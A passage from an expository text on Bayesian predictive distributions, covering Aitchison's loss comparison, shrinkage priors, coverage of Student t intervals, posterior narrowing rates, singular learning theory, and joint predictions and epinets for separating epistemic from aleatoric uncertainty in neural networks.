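In models simple enough to solve exactly, a Bayesian prediction made from little data is wider than a plug-in prediction, but the extra width alone does not make it better. Shalizi (2026), in *Predictive Distributions in Statistics*, notes that both kinds of prediction converge on the true distribution under suitable conditions, and considers it "not at all obvious" that the extra width gets anything right before then. John Aitchison gave a clear answer for one standard model in 1975 by calculating each prediction's average loss.

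### Aitchison's comparison

Suppose each of $n$ observations is a list of $d$ numbers, and each number is an unknown mean plus independent normal noise with variance 1. Write $\mu$ for the list of means and $\bar y$ for the average observation. Aitchison scored a predictive density $q$ by its Kullback-Leibler loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int p(y\mid\mu)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid\mu)}{q(y)}\,dy$$

This is the average amount by which $q$'s log density falls below that of a forecaster who knows $\mu$, when outcomes are drawn from the true distribution. It is zero only if $q$ is the true distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

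The plug-in prediction and the flat-prior Bayesian prediction are both normal with centre $\bar y$. Their variances in each coordinate are 1 and $1+1/n$. To compare them, give the prediction any variance $c$ and work out the loss. A new outcome differs from $\bar y$ because of its own noise, with variance 1, and because of the error in $\bar y$, with variance $1/n$. Putting the average squared distance $1+1/n$ into the normal log density gives the expected loss over all $d$ coordinates:

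$$R(c)=\frac d2\left[\log c+\frac{1+1/n}{c}-1\right]$$

For the plug-in prediction, $c=1$ and the expected loss is $d/(2n)$. Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c=1+1/n$, which is the Bayesian variance, and the loss there is $\frac d2\log(1+1/n)$. The Bayesian loss is always smaller because $\log(1+x)<x$ for every positive $x$. Neither loss depends on the true mean $\mu$, so the advantage is the same wherever the mean lies.

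| Observations $n$ | Plug-in loss for $d=1$, in nats | Bayesian loss for $d=1$, in nats | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.347 | 31% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.203 | 19% |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.091 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00498 | 0.5% |

After one observation, the plug-in prediction gives the next outcome, on geometric average, 61% of its true density, and the Bayesian prediction gives it 71%. The reduction in loss is about $d/(4n^2)$, so it shrinks much faster than the loss itself, and nearly all the benefit of the extra width comes in the first few observations.

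Widening the plug-in prediction a little always improves it, because the slope of $R(c)$ at $c=1$ is negative. The width doesn't have to be exactly right. After one observation, the best variance is 2, but any variance between 1 and about 4.9 does better than the plug-in variance of 1. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) extends this to other estimates of the mean, in any number of dimensions. The argument works as long as the estimate's average squared error stays above some positive level.

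The result depends on how one measures loss. Reversing the Kullback-Leibler loss means averaging over outcomes drawn from the prediction instead of the truth. *On Predictive Density Estimation under α-divergence Loss* (2018) covers a family of losses that runs from the ordinary version to the reversed one. The best amount of widening shrinks steadily along this family, from the full Bayesian amount to none. The ordinary loss is large when an outcome occurs that the prediction made very improbable, while the reversed loss is large when the prediction spreads probability over outcomes that are rare. The ordinary version is more practical for checking forecasts because anyone can compare two predictions by the log density they gave to the outcomes that occurred, without knowing the true distribution.

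Aitchison also proved that, for any proper prior, the Bayesian prediction has the lowest expected loss averaged over that prior. This is because, given the data, the only part of the posterior average loss that depends on $q$ is $-\int p(y\mid D)\log q(y)\,dy$, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p(y\mid D)$. But the expected loss can still be large at values of $\mu$ that the prior makes unlikely. Suppose we have one observation in one dimension and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The Bayesian prediction's expected loss is then 0.12 nats if $\mu=0$ but 0.87 if $\mu=3$. The plug-in prediction's is 0.50 for every $\mu$, so the Bayesian prediction does worse when $\mu$ is more than 2.14 from zero. The prior gives such values a probability of only 3%.

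Shalizi's doubt therefore has a good answer for a normal mean with a flat prior, where the extra spread improves predictions at every $\mu$. With an informative prior, the general guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the prior the modeller chose.

### Shrinkage priors from three dimensions up

The flat prior is not always the best choice, even when nothing is known about $\mu$. *Improved Minimax Predictive Densities Under Kullback-Leibler Loss* (George, Liang and Xu, 2006) gives a direct proof that the flat-prior prediction is minimax, meaning that no other prediction has a lower worst-case loss. In one or two dimensions it is also admissible, which means no other prediction does at least as well at every $\mu$ and better at some. *Admissible Predictive Density Estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) proves the two-dimensional case. But Fumiyasu Komaki showed in 2001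 that in three or more dimensions, a prior with density proportional to $\|\mu\|^{-(d-2)}$ gives lower expected loss than the flat prior at every $\mu$.

This prior pulls the prediction towards zero. In many dimensions some pull is useful because the errors in $\bar y$ tend to make it too long: its average squared length is $\|\mu\|^2+d/n$. George, Liang and Xu (2012), in *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction*, relate the gain to the older problem of estimating $\mu$ itself. For the model here, their identity becomes

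$$R_{\text{flat}}-R_{\text{shrink}}=\frac12\int_{1/(n+1)}^{1/n}\frac{\Delta(v)}{v^2}\,dv,$$

where $\Delta(v)$ is the reduction in expected squared error when the same prior is used to estimate $\mu$ from a single measurement with noise variance $v$. Any prior that gives better estimates of the mean throughout this range of noise levels therefore gives better predictions as well. The benefit is greatest when $\mu$ is near the point towards which the prior pulls, and it grows with the number of dimensions. It fades towards zero as $\mu$ moves away. The modeller can choose any point as the target, so a good guess brings a large gain and a bad one costs nothing in expected loss.

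Brown and colleagues also show that every admissible prediction in this problem is a Bayesian prediction for some prior, possibly an improper one such as the flat prior. A plug-in prediction that uses the data is inadmissible because it is only as wide as the noise, and averaging over any posterior with some spread gives a wider distribution.

### Exact coverage with unknown noise

Coverage, which average loss does not measure, is how often an interval contains the new measurement. When the mean and variance of normal measurements are both unknown, the Bayesian prediction under the standard reference prior is a Student's t distribution, and its intervals have exactly their stated coverage.

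Suppose the true mean $\mu$ and noise standard deviation $\sigma$ are fixed and only the data vary. The difference $y_*-\bar y$ between the next measurement and the sample mean is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2(1+1/n)$. The sample variance $s^2$ is independent of this difference, and $(n-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cancel in the ratio $t=(y_*-\bar y)/\bigl(s\sqrt{1+1/n}\bigr)$, so $t$ has Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The Bayesian calculation gives $t$ the same distribution, but holds the data fixed and treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as unknown. A 95% Bayesian interval therefore contains the next measurement in exactly 95% of repetitions, for every $\mu$, every $\sigma$ and every sample size of at least two. This is an unusually strong result, because Bayesian intervals generally have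 exact coverage only on average over the prior.

The plug-in interval $\bar y\pm1.96s$ contains the next measurement when $|t|$ is less than $1.96/\sqrt{1+1/n}$. The t distribution then gives its coverage:

| Measurements $n$ | Plug-in interval | Interval widened only for the unknown mean | Student t interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.4% | 70.0% | 95% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 81.1% | 95% |
| 5 | 85.2% | 87.8% | 95% |
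| 10 | 90.6% | 91.8% | 95% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 93.5% | 95% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 94.7% | 95% |

With two measurements, the plug-in interval misses more than a third of outcomes, about seven times as many as intended. Widening it to allow for the unknown mean removes only a small part of the excess misses.

Exact coverage depends on the prior as well as the model. Minka's alternative uninformative prior produces much shorter intervals in very small samples, but their coverage is 80% with two measurements and 92% with five. This is still better coverage than the plug-in interval provides.

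Even the exact 95% coverage is an average over datasets. Suppose the noise standard deviation is 1 and two measurements differ by only 0.02. The t interval extends 0.22 on each side of their average, and intervals from such pairs contain the next measurement about 14% of the time. Other pairs lie far apart and give intervals that almost always contain it, which brings the average back to 95%. Someone who has only the two close measurements cannot tell that they are unusually close.

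### Narrowing on average, widening after a surprise

Whenever the posterior variance is finite, another observation lowers it on average or leaves it unchanged. This follows from the law of total variance, here for an unknown number $\theta$ and the next observation $y$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D)=\mathbb E\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D,y)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb E[\theta\mid D,y]\bigr)$$

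The last term, the variance of the updated mean, can't be negative, and it is zero only if the observation is certain to leave the mean unchanged.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use this identity to test whether people's beliefs change as a Bayesian's would. Before two tosses of a fair coin, the probability of two heads is 1/4, with variance 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 1/2, and the second toss moves it to 0 or 1. If the first toss is tails, it falls to 0 and stays there. The squared movements add up to 5/16 in half the cases and 1/16 in the other half, so they average 3/16, which equals the initial variance, all of which the two tosses remove. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that beliefs moved about 20%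 more than uncertainty fell. In betting-market prices for sporting events, movement and uncertainty reduction were close to equal after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

A particular observation can still increase the variance, as a tail after three heads did for the coin. After eight successes in eight trials, starting from a uniform prior, the posterior for the success rate is a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 1. Its variance is 0.0082. Another success lowers this to 0.0069, while a failure raises it to 0.0124, an increase of about half. The model gives a failure a probability of 0.1, so the expected variance is

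$$0.9\times0.0069+0.1\times0.0124=0.0074,$$

which is below the present 0.0082, as the theorem requires. After a failure, the predictive variance of the next trial also rises, from 0.09 to 0.15.

*Does additional data always reduce posterior variance?* (Cook, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, for Beta distributions, an outcome lowers the variance if the odds against it were no more than two to one. The same algebra shows that an outcome raises the variance exactly when its predictive probability was below $N/(3N+2)$, where $N$ is the sum of the two Beta parameters. This threshold is 0.31 in the example and approaches one third as $N$ grows.

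The increase can last beyond a single observation. A commenter on the blog post *Adding more information can make the variance go up* (2011) considers three successes followed by three failures, again from a uniform prior. The variance is 2/75 after the three successes and 2/72 after all six trials, so it is slightly higher with twice the data. Increases are routine when events arrive at an unknown constant rate. With a gamma prior, the posterior variance of the rate is $(\alpha+k)/(\beta+t)^2$ after $k$ events in time $t$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the prior. Cook (2026) points out in *Posterior variance* that this variance jumps up at every event and declines between events.

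All these cases involve a posterior with one tail longer than the other. Dew-Becker, Giglio and Molavi (2025), in *The inherent nonlinearity in learning*, derive a general rule for information that arrives continuously: a signal changes the posterior variance in proportion to the posterior's third moment, which is positive when the upper tail is longer and negative when the lower tail is. Uncertainty therefore rises after news that points towards the longer tail and falls after news that points towards the shorter one. They use the rule to explain why stock-market volatility rises when prices fall, since investors who fear crashes have beliefs with a long lower tail.

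A normal posterior has a third moment of zero, so neither good nor bad news has this effect on its width. In linear regression with known noise, only the narrowing derived earlier remains, so predictions never widen. *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* (Williams, Qazaz and colleagues, 1995) proves that the variance given all the data is no greater than the variance given any subset. Calculating the variance from one data point at a time therefore gives an upper limit on the width. *An upper bound on the Bayesian error bars for generalized linear regression* (Qazaz, Williams and Bishop, 1997) develops a bound of this kind, which takes much less computation than the full variance.

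It is not necessarily good that predictions never widen. Williams and colleagues describe a dataset with many observations in one region and a single observation in another. The crowded region determines the estimate of the noise, which the model assumes is the same everywhere. At the isolated point, the predictive variance is less than twice this noise estimate, so the model is highly confident there based on one observation.

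### The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and the 1/n rate

The Bernstein-von Mises theorem gives the rate of narrowing for a large class of models. Suppose the data come from the model with true parameter $\theta_0$. For large $n$, the posterior is then close to a normal distribution:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \frac{1}{n}F^{-1}\right)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate and $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood of one observation curves downwards around $\theta_0$. When the curvature is high, nearby parameter values give noticeably different predictions, so each observation does more to distinguish them.

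The argument starts from the logarithm of the posterior, which is the log prior plus $n$ log-likelihood terms. Near $\hat\theta$ the slope of the log-likelihood is zero, so its leading variation is quadratic:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D)\approx\text{constant}+\log p(\theta)-\frac n2(\theta-\hat\theta)^{\top}F(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

The quadratic term grows with $n$ but the log prior does not, so eventually only parameter values within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ of $\hat\theta$ keep appreciable weight. A smooth prior is almost constant over so small a region, and the exponential of a quadratic is a normal density, so the posterior is approximately normal with covariance $F^{-1}/n$. Because $\hat\theta$ varies around $\theta_0$ with the same covariance, the coverage of Bayesian intervals for the parameter approaches the stated level.

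For a mean prediction $m(\theta)$ with gradient $g$, the epistemic variance is approximately $g^{\top}F^{-1}g/n$. For a coin, the theorem gives a posterior variance of about $\theta_0(1-\theta_0)/n$, close to the exact value under a uniform prior, $m(1-m)/(n+3)$. For linear regression with $d$ coefficients and noise variance $\sigma^2$, Williams and colleagues show that the epistemic variance, averaged over the observed inputs, is at most $\sigma^2d/n$.

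Halving the posterior standard deviation takes four times as much data, but halving the predictive standard deviation's excess over the noise takes only about twice as much. With noise standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ observations, the predictive standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+a/n}$ for some constant $a$, which is approximately $\sigma+a/(2\sigma n)$. The extra width therefore stops being visible well before the parameters are known precisely.

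The relevant $n$ depends on the input. Williams and colleagues derive an approximation in which the epistemic variance is inversely proportional to the number of nearby observations. They confirmed it with simulated data, using three linear models fitted to 1,000 points and a small neural network fitted to 200. They note that it holds only where data is dense, and there the noise is much larger than the epistemic variance. It is of little use for inputs far from the data, where the width matters most.

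The theorem requires a smooth likelihood, a prior density that is positive around $\theta_0$, and a number of parameters that stays fixed as the data grows. Different parameter values must give different distributions, and $\theta_0$ must not lie on the edge of the allowed range. Laplace's sunrise example breaks the last condition if the sun is certain to rise, because $\theta_0$ is then 1. After $n$ successes in a row, the posterior concentrates near 1 with a standard deviation of about $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and its shape is exponential instead of normal. The theorem also assumes that the model includes the true distribution, and its coverage guarantee fails if the model doesn't.

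### Adding up what each observation teaches

Mutual information gives another route to the same rate, and it connects the width of a prediction to Aitchison's losses. By the chain rule, the information that $n$ observations carry about the parameters is the sum of what each one adds to those before it:

$$I(\theta;y_1,\dots,y_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(\theta;y_k\mid y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

Each term on the right is the epistemic uncertainty about the next observation, averaged over the data that might have come before.

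For a model with $d$ parameters that satisfies the Bernstein-von Mises conditions, the total grows like $\frac d2\log n$. With $n$ observations, each parameter can be located to within about $1/\sqrt n$, which is enough to distinguish roughly $\sqrt n$ values of each parameter and $n^{d/2}$ combinations of all $d$. The logarithm of $n^{d/2}$ is $\frac d2\log n$. For normal means with unit noise and a normal prior of variance 1, the exact total is $\frac d2\log(1+n)$. With $d=1$, this is 0.35 nats after one observation, 1.20 after ten, 2.31 after a hundred and 3.45 after a thousand. Each tenfold increase in data adds about the same amount, so the 900 observations from the 101st to the 1,000th add roughly as much as the 90 from the 11th to the 100th.

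The individual terms can't increase when the observations are independent and identically distributed given $\theta$. Each term is the entropy of the next observation given the earlier ones, minus its entropy given $\theta$. The entropy given $\theta$ is the same every time, while having more earlier observations can only lower the average entropy of the next one. If terms that never increase add up to about $\frac d2\log n$, each new term has to be about

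$$\frac d2\log\frac{n+1}{n}\approx\frac{d}{2n}.$$

For the normal mean with a flat prior, the term after $n$ observations is exactly $\frac d2\log(1+1/n)$, which is also the expected loss of Aitchison's Bayesian prediction. This is no coincidence, because in any model

$$I(y_*;\theta\mid D)=\int p(\theta\mid D)\;\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(y_*\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(y_*\mid D)\bigr)\,d\theta.$$

The left side is the model's epistemic uncertainty, and the right side is the expected loss from not knowing the parameters. If the true parameter is drawn from the prior, this uncertainty therefore equals the average loss, and anyone can compute it without knowing the true parameter. This is about the best theoretical reason to read the width as a measure of reliability, but it holds only if the prior and the model are right.

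*Asymptotically Minimax Bayes Predictive Densities* (Aslan, 2006) shows that, in models that satisfy the usual smoothness conditions, the leading term of the expected loss is $d/(2n)$ for Bayesian predictions with any smooth positive prior. The maximum-likelihood plug-in prediction has the same leading term. The choice of prior, and the choice between averaging and plugging in, affect only terms of order $1/n^2$. The normal mean follows this pattern, since averaging reduces its expected loss by about $d/(4n^2)$.

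### Watanabe's learning coefficient

Neural networks violate one of the conditions behind these results, because many different weights can produce the same function. For example, a network with one hidden unit and two weights, $a$ and $b$, computes $a\tanh(bx)$ from an input $x$. If the true function is zero everywhere, every pair with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is correct. These pairs form a cross in the plane, and no amount of data will narrow the posterior to a single point on it.

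Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, developed for such models, replaces the parameter count with a quantity $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, which measures how much of the prior is nearly correct. Let $K(\theta)$ be the Kullback-Leibler loss from using parameter value $\theta$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the prior probability that $K(\theta)<\varepsilon$ falls like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, apart from possible logarithmic factors. In an ordinary model, $K$ is quadratic around a single correct point, so the region where $K(\theta)<\varepsilon$ has a radius of about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in each of $d$ directions. Its volume is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$, which gives $\lambda=d/2$.

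After $n$ observations, the posterior is concentrated mainly on parameter values with $K(\theta)$ up to about $1/n$, which had a prior probability of about $n^{-\lambda}$. The plausible region has therefore shrunk by a factor of about $n^{\lambda}$, and the Bayesian prediction's total loss over those observations is the logarithm of this factor, about $\lambda\log n$. Its expected loss on the next observation is about $\lambda/n$, which is the usual $d/(2n)$ for an ordinary model.

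For the one-unit network with a true function of zero, $K$ is proportional to $a^2b^2$ near the centre of the cross. The region where $|ab|<\sqrt\varepsilon$ has an area of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. The network has two weights but learns at the rate of a model with one parameter. If the true function is $2\tanh(x)$, the data determines both weights, except that changing the sign of both leaves the function the same, and $\lambda$ is 1. So the same network with the same prior can narrow its predictions at different rates depending on the function it is learning, and simpler functions take less data.

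Averaging over the posterior also matters more here than in ordinary models. When the truth is zero, the maximum-likelihood fit uses whichever value of $b$ best matches the noise in the sample. Its expected loss is still of order $1/n$, but with a coefficient above 1/2, so the Bayesian prediction's expected loss stays proportionally lower however much data there is.

Counting parameters fails for large networks. For a network with 10 million weights trained on 50,000 images in ten classes, the formula $d/(2n)$ gives 100 nats of epistemic uncertainty per label, but the mutual information between the parameters and a label with ten possible values can't exceed $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. Watanabe's $\lambda$ may be far smaller than half the number of weights, but its exact value is usually unknown for large networks, and his theorem describes what happens when the data grows while the network stays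 fixed. We therefore need to measure how fast large networks' predictions narrow at practical sizes.

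## Telling missing data apart from chance

To measure how fast a model's predictions narrow, we first have to choose which predictions to look at, because a prediction of a single outcome may not show how much data it is based on. In the coin model with a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is 1/2 both after 1 head in 2 tosses and after 50 heads in 100. But a forecast of several tosses together differs between the two cases.

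### Forecasting ten tosses

The tosses are independent if the coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, is fixed, but they become dependent when we average over the posterior for $\theta$. A head on the next toss is evidence that $\theta$ is high, which makes a head on the following toss more likely. Another head raises the predicted probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 after 1 head in 2 tosses, but only from 0.5 to 0.505 after 50 heads in 100.

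To see what this does to a longer forecast, count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and let $m$ be the posterior mean of $\theta$. Two future tosses both land heads with probability $\mathbb E[\theta^2\mid D]$, so their covariance is $\mathbb E[\theta^2\mid D]-m^2$, which is the posterior variance of $\theta$. The variance of the number of heads in $k$ tosses is the sum of $k$ single-toss variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, one for each ordered pair:

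$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{heads in }k\text{ tosses})=k\,m(1-m)+k(k-1)\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta\mid D)=k\,m(1-m)\left(1+\frac{k-1}{n+3}\right)$$

The last step uses the posterior variance after $n$ tosses with a uniform prior, $m(1-m)/(n+3)$. With $k=1$ the bracket equals 1 and $n$ drops out, so you can't tell the sample size from the forecast of one toss. With $k=10$ and $m=1/2$, the variance is $2.5\times(1+9/5)=7$ after two tosses and $2.5\times(1+9/103)=2.72$ after a hundred. For a coin known to be fair, the covariances are zero and the variance is 2.5.

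| Past tosses | Probability that the next is heads | Standard deviation of heads in the next ten | Exactly five heads | At most two or at least eight heads | Ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 12.6% | 40.6% | 3.8% |
| 50 heads in 100 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 23.5% | 12.6% | 0.15% |
| Certainly fair coin | 0.5 | 1.58 | 24.6% | 10.9% | 0.10% |

The first two rows are beta-binomial distributions, which are binomial distributions averaged over a Beta posterior for $\theta$. After only two tosses, a very lopsided result is quite likely because the coin may be biased. After a hundred tosses, the forecast is almost the same as for a fair coin.

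Longer forecasts separate the cases further. As $k$ grows, the chance variation in the fraction of heads averages out, and the distribution of that fraction approaches the posterior for $\theta$. A forecast of a very long run therefore contains everything in the posterior, expressed as outcomes that people can count.

### Pairs of labels

The same idea applies to a neural network that labels images. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck, and assigns each a probability of one half. This may be because people are divided about the drawing, or because they all agree but the network has had too little training to predict their answer.

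A joint prediction is one probability distribution over several outcomes together, such as two people's answers. If opinion is evenly divided, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4, and hearing the first answer doesn't help to predict the second. If everyone agrees but we don't know on which answer, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have probability 1/2, and the first answer is enough to predict the second. An ordinary network predicts only one answer at a time. Multiplying these predictions gives 1/4 for every combination, as if all the uncertainty were chance.

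Mutual information also separates these cases, but it compares parameter values, which nobody observes, whereas a joint prediction about two answers can be checked by asking two people. Suppose we collect many drawings for which a model makes the same joint prediction, and the model is calibrated on pairs. Over these drawings, the average true probability of "rabbit" is $m$, the predicted probability that one person answers "rabbit", and the average of its square is the predicted probability of "rabbit, rabbit". Subtracting $m^2$ from the second average gives the variance of the true probability around $m$, as it did for the coin. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) develops this into a training method in which a network is given one expert's answer while predicting another's. If the first answer changes the prediction for the second, the network lacked information that the expert had. The paper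 proves that a calibrated model of pairs yields confidence intervals for the true probabilities. The method requires collecting two independent answers to the same question.

### Why joint predictions matter for decisions

Osband and colleagues give two theorems about decisions that depend on several labels. One is that perfect single predictions can lead to decisions no better than random guessing. Their proof amounts to the following game. Several people label the same drawing, and they will either all say "rabbit" or all say "duck", with equal probability. A player guesses each of the $\tau$ labels in advance and receives

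$$1-\left(\frac{\text{right guesses}-\text{wrong guesses}}{\tau}\right)^2.$$

The best plan is to guess "rabbit" for half the people and "duck" for the other half, because exactly half the guesses are then right and the reward is certain to be 1. But a player who multiplies the single predictions treats the labels as independent. To that player, every list of guesses has the same expected reward, $1-1/\tau$, so the player may as well choose at random, which does earn that amount on average. This is half of what the best plan earns with two labels and 90% with ten. The loss shrinks as the number of labels grows, so the theorem doesn't mean that the loss is always large.

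The other theorem is that good joint predictions are enough. Let $P$ be the exact Bayesian joint prediction, let $Q$ be an approximation to it, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. Choosing the action that looks best under $Q$ then costs at most

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$$

in expected reward. The proof is short. Replacing $P$ by $Q$ changes the expected reward of any action by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. This can hurt twice, by making the chosen action look too good and by making the best action look too bad. Pinsker's inequality limits the largest difference to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, and twice that is the bound. A loss of 0.005 nats, for example, guarantees that the shortfall is at most 0.1. The benchmark is the best decision according to the exact Bayesian prediction, so the theorem is no protection against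 a bad prior or a wrong model.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves this bound and gives a more natural example. A service can recommend two films to a user who belongs to one of two equally common types. Users of the first type are almost certain to like film A and never like film B, and the reverse is true for the second type, so each film has a 50% chance of success. Films C and D each have a 73% chance with one type and 50% with the other, or 62% on average. C and D are each better than A or B individually, but there is a more than 10% chance that a user dislikes both C and D, while almost everyone likes either A or B.

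Joint predictions also show when it is worth experimenting. Suppose someone can toss either of two coins, ten times in all, and wants as many heads as possible. One coin is fair. The other always lands the same way, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. Both have a 50% chance of heads on the first toss. Tossing the fair coin all ten times gives 5 heads on average. Starting with the unknown coin, and switching to the fair one if the first toss is tails, gives an average of 7.25.

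This pair of coins comes from *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021), which tests how well neural networks make joint predictions. It generates artificial yes-or-no classification problems with random neural networks, so the true label probabilities are available. Here are the average Kullback-Leibler losses for five methods:

| Method | Loss on one label | Loss on ten labels together |
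|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling from the posterior | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A deep ensemble is several networks trained from different random starts, and Monte Carlo dropout repeats a prediction with randomly disabled units. Researchers use both as substitutes for Bayesian averaging that need less computation, but here their joint predictions were hardly better than those of one ordinary network. Prior functions are fixed random functions, a different one added to each network in the ensemble, so that the networks' predictions still differ where there is no data. Adding them cut the joint loss by a quarter but made no difference to the single predictions. Most of that benefit came when training data was scarce. The researchers also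 used these methods to choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. The reward a method lost was closely correlated with its joint loss, but not significantly with its loss on single labels.

### The epinet

To make good joint predictions, a method needs many plausible versions of a network. An ensemble supplies them at the cost of training each one in full. Osband and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, the epinet, which is a small network attached to a large one. Its inputs are the large network's internal features and a list of random numbers, $z$. Its output is added to the large network's output, so each value of $z$ gives a slightly different classifier. The joint prediction multiplies the label probabilities for each $z$ and then averages:

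$$p(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\mathbb E_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,z)\right]$$

This is the coin calculation with $z$ in place of $\theta$. If the predictions don't vary with $z$, the labels are independent and all the uncertainty counts as chance.

Part of the epinet has fixed random weights, which make predictions vary with $z$ before any training. The rest learns by minimizing the ordinary loss on single labels, with fresh values of $z$ at each step. To fit the training labels for every $z$, the learned part must cancel this variation at the training examples, but the variation can remain elsewhere. For linear regression with normal noise, Osband and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as the list $z$ gets longer. They have no such proof for deep networks.

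Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared an ensemble of 100 ResNet-50s, a standard image network, with single ResNet-50s that each had an epinet attached. The epinet barely changed the accuracy of single predictions. It did far better than the ensemble on joint predictions and used fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's members combined.

Osband and colleagues tested joint predictions by taking two photographs at a time, repeating them at random to make a batch of ten, and giving every copy the label of its original. They did this because the labels of two random photographs are almost independent, so a joint prediction about ten different photographs would reveal little. They acknowledge that a method could exploit the repetition, and they obtained similar results after cropping and flipping the copies at random. But the copies still share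 a label, so a method scores better if it attributes all its uncertainty about a photograph to missing data, even if people would disagree about what the photograph shows. One of the better competitors, whose joint loss was close to that of the ensemble of 100, was designed to model noisy labels. The test is therefore good evidence that the epinet can represent dependence between labels with little computation, but weaker evidence that it attributes the right amount of uncertainty to missing data. The results also got worse quickly when the fixed random part was too large, so the modeller's initial assumptions matter, as they do for any prior.

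### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Most researchers separate ignorance from chance by computing the mutual information between a single label and the parameters, rather than by using joint predictions. They call this quantity the epistemic uncertainty. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes this entropy-based approach as arguably the most common in machine learning. It separates the two coins from the start of this section, with mutual information of 0.16 bits after 1 head in 2 tosses and 0.007 bits after 50 heads in 100.

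Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but argue that mutual information isn't a good measure of ignorance. One property they require of such a measure is that it be largest when the learner knows nothing, which for a coin they take to mean a uniform distribution over $\theta$. The average entropy of a toss is then 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information, so a learner with no data at all appears to face mostly noise. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when $\theta$ is either 0 or 1 with even odds, but someone with that belief already knows that the coin always lands the same way. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

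How much this matters depends on how far ahead one is forecasting. Mutual information with one toss correctly measures how much of the uncertainty about that toss comes from not knowing $\theta$. Under the uniform distribution that share is small, because even someone who learned $\theta$ would usually remain unsure of the result. Over more tosses, the uniform distribution overtakes the belief that $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Under that belief, the first toss supplies one bit about $\theta$ and later tosses supply nothing. Starting from the uniform distribution, the total is 0.28 bits after one toss, passes 1 bit at the seventh, and reaches 1.23 bits after ten and 2.7 after a hundred. The uniform belief does involve more ignorance of $\theta$, but a forecast of a single toss does not reveal it.

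Another objection from Wimmer and colleagues is harder to answer. Suppose $\theta$ is uniform between 0.3 and 0.7, or uniform between 0.45 and 0.85. They think the ignorance should be the same in both cases because the ranges are equally wide, but the mutual information is 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 for the second. The scores differ because entropy curves more sharply away from one half. The same spread in the probabilities can therefore produce different epistemic uncertainty scores for different inputs.

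They also question whether total uncertainty should be the sum of the two parts. They argue that the total and the epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum when learning starts. If the two have the same scale, subtracting the epistemic part from the total leaves zero for noise, even when the process is noisy. They regard the difference as at best a lower limit on the true noise, and this limit should rise towards the right value as data comes in.

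In their experiments the estimated noise did the opposite. They trained deep ensembles and another approximate Bayesian method on 1% to 100% of two standard image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs. In three of the four combinations of method and dataset, the estimated noise started high and fell as training data increased. The estimated epistemic uncertainty also fell, as it should, but it was usually low even when data was scarce and accuracy poor, because some of the uncertainty from lack of data was counted as noise. These results reflect both the behaviour of mutual information and errors in approximating the posterior, since an ensemble of ten networks can easily miss hypotheses that are consistent with the data. They are a good reason not to treat the reported split as a measurement of the noise in the data.

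### Uncertainty as expected loss

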